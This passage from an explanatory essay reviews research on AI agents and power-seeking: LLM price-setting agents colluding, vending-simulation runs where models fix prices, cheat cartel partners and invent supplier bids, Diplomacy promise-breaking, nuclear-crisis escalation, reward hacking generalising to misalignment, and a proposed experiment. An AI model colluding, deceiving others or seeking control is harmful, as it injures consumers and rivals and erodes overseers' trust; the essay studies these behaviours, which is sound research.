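Neither study shows what a model would learn from the history of coups. The documents were about AIs, so it makes sense that a model trained to act as an AI assistant would apply them to its own role, but it may treat a story about a Bolivian colonel as a fact about other people.

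Models may also learn which kinds of behaviour go together. An Anthropic paper quoted in *Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (2025) suggests that models learn from pretraining to associate reward hacking with bad intentions. Rewarding a model for cheating can then make it behave worse in unrelated ways. Adding one line saying that the cheating was acceptable reduced this effect. If most stories present people who grab power as villains, training an AI to grab power might have a similar side effect, even if the villains in those stories lose.

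### Agents that set prices

Experiments with AI agents show what models do when power would help them with a task. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had two copies of GPT-4 set prices for competing firms over 300 rounds. The agents could not message each other. Each saw both firms' past prices and its own sales and profits, and could leave notes for itself.

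The main instruction was to "set prices which maximize the user's profit in the long run". It did not mention colluding, avoiding price wars or obeying competition law. One version of the prompt repeated that profit was the goal and told the agent not to undermine that goal. Another added that undercutting the competitor usually increases sales. In later experiments, the researchers added an instruction to prefer earlier profits, and tried the profit-focused version on the newer GPT-5.2. Each unit cost 1 to make.

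| Situation | Average price | Average profit per firm |
|---|---|---|
| Competitive benchmark | 1.47 | 22.3 |
| GPT-4, told that lower prices sell more | 1.69 | 28.6 |
| GPT-4, also told to prefer earlier profits | 1.69 | 28.3 |
| GPT-5.2, told to focus on profit | 1.79 | 27.2 |
| Both firms under one monopolist | 1.92 | 33.8 |

The competitive benchmark is the price at which neither firm could gain by changing its own price in a single round. All the agents charged more than that. GPT-4 agents with the profit-focused instruction charged the most, sometimes more than a monopolist would, and earned close to the monopoly profit.

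The agents seem to have set high prices partly to avoid price wars. They tended to follow each other's price cuts and increases. An agent set higher prices when the researchers replaced its notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war, and lower prices when the sentence was about undercutting. Each replacement moved prices by about 5% of the monopoly profit margin.

We do not know where the agents learned to avoid price wars. Fish and colleagues note that researchers cannot yet trace this kind of behaviour to particular training documents. They suggest that models might learn it partly from public writing about competition law. If so, future models could learn a little more about collusion from every new cartel case. But an agent could also work out from the prices it sees that a price war would be expensive.

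Asking a model about its intentions may not help much. When the researchers asked ChatGPT whether it would lead them to collude with other sellers, the answer was no. The model might honestly refuse to arrange a cartel and still help keep prices high by following a competitor's pricing.

This behaviour is closer to a quiet cartel than to a bid for dominance, since neither agent tried to drive the other out. When an agent told about undercutting faced a profit-focused one, it charged less and earned more. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), other agents running multi-product firms tended to split markets by specialising in different products.

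### Vending machines and broken promises

Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, has models run simulated vending machines for a year. In one version, several agents sell at the same location and can email one another. The instructions make ruthless behaviour more likely. BusinessDay reports that Andon Labs told Claude Opus 4.6 to do "whatever it takes" to maximise its bank balance. According to Claude World, the model persuaded all three competitors to charge $2.50 for standard items and $3 for water.

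Later models varied a lot in their willingness to fix prices. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes five competitive runs in which only Claude Fable 5 proposed price-fixing. Claude Opus 4.8 accepted such offers, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 never accepted one. In Andon Labs' other business simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. If the two models were equally likely to form cartels, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 10% of the time.

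Fable 5 also planned to turn a competitor into a customer that depended on it for supplies, so that it could dictate the competitor's prices. This is more clearly an attempt to gain power over a rival. But Fable 5 finished behind both GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8.

The models gave different reasons for refusing to collude. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8 seemed to refuse mainly when it expected to be punished, while the older Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote that "ethics and integrity matter more than short-term gains". A model that behaves well only to avoid a penalty may stop when the penalty is removed. However, a model's written reasons may not be its real ones, and several of these models also wrote that they were in a simulation, so they may have treated price-fixing as a move in a game.

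Agents also cheated one another, a temptation that human cartel members face too. Reece (2026) quotes a TechCrunch account of a run in which GPT-5.6 Sol persuaded its competitors to sell drinks for at least $2.15, then cut its own price to $2.14. Each drink cost the sellers $1.50. If three sellers split 300 sales equally at $2.15, each makes $65. If one of them drops its price to $2.14 and gets all 300 sales, it makes $192 before the others respond.

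Aggressive methods sometimes accompanied high profits. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 set a record average balance of $11,182 while inventing bids from suppliers. To find out whether the dishonesty helped, Andon Labs would need to run the same model with a rule against it and compare the balances.

### War and strategy games

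Diplomacy is a board game in which players make and break alliances while trying to conquer Europe, so its rules reward seeking power. In *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025), models playing as France broke 60–78% of their promises to support another player or join an attack. They were more likely to keep promises to stay neutral or defend someone. Breaking promises is a normal part of the game, and good human players do it too.

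*AI Arms and Influence* (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play opposing leaders in a nuclear crisis. None ever chose to give in or withdraw, even under severe pressure, although they sometimes reduced the level of violence. Threats led the other side to escalate more often than to comply, much as the balancing theory of alliances would predict. But a leader who refuses to back down may only be trying to avoid being dominated.

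In simpler settings, models can be less selfish than the incentives suggest. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of research on AI agents, concludes that they are surprisingly cooperative in games that reward self-interest, but surprisingly bad at games that require coordination. That weakness might make it harder for them to organise something like a coup. In the auction experiment in *Emergent Price Fixing by LLM Auction Agents*, however, every model tested used private messages to form cartels.

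The instructions and rules explain much of this behaviour. An agent that fixes prices after being told to maximise profit has shown that it will use a harmful method to do its job, but not that it wants power for any other purpose. To find that out, researchers would have to test whether agents seek control when their task doesn't call for it.

### Power as an end in itself

An AI might come to want power even when power no longer serves its other goals. Dan Hendrycks, Mantas Mazeika and Thomas Woodside suggest in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) that a goal an AI first pursues as a means can become a goal in its own right. People sometimes start by wanting money for what it buys and end up wanting money itself. If training repeatedly rewards an AI after it gains resources or influence, the AI might learn to value them for their own sake.

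An AI that valued control for its own sake would seek power at lower odds of success. Suppose winning control is worth 10 to an AI for what it can do with that control, failing is worth −10 and staying put is worth 2. The AI then needs a 60% chance of success to break even. If it also values control for its own sake, and this raises the value of winning to 20, it needs only 40%. Persuading it to forgo power in exchange for something else would also become harder, because the offer would have to make up for the control itself as well as what the AI could do with it.

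The hypothesis is plausible but largely untested. Researchers could train agents on many tasks in which extra computing power or access helps, then give them tasks in which it is useless or slightly lowers their reward. An agent that had learned to seek power only as a means should stop acquiring it once it understood the change. An agent that continued might have started to value power itself, or it might have a habit that further experience would correct. To tell which, researchers would need to check that the agent knew the extra computing power or access was useless, and see whether it would give up part of its reward to keep it.

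### The missing experiment

No published study appears to link what a model has learned about coups or monopolies to its own power-seeking. A good experiment would train several copies of one model on different histories of human power-seeking, such as one in which 80% of attempts succeed and another in which 20% do. The documents would need to match in length, tone and moral judgement, and none should mention AI. Tice and colleagues changed their models' choices with documents added in the last 1% of training, so this experiment would take much less compute than pretraining each model from scratch.

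The researchers would first ask each copy how often such attempts succeed, to check that the documents had changed its beliefs. They would then give it an ordinary job, such as managing a budget alongside other agents, without telling it to win or maximise anything. During the job, it would get a chance to take over another agent's permissions, which would help with the job but break a rule.

The experiment should also separate calculation from imitation. Suppose taking over is worth 10 if it works and −10 if it fails, and doing nothing is worth 0, so the break-even chance is 50%. If nobody tells the copies the odds and they rely on their reading, the copy trained on the successful history should try and the other should not. If the researchers say that the chance of success is 30%, and the copies accept that figure, neither should try. If copies trained on the successful history still tried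 more often than the others, the history would have affected their choices in some way other than by changing their estimate of the odds.

Finally, the researchers would repeat the test after normal post-training. Hu and colleagues found that this training removed the worst effects of their documents but not always the milder ones. A changed belief about history might be especially likely to survive, because safety training is unlikely to target it.
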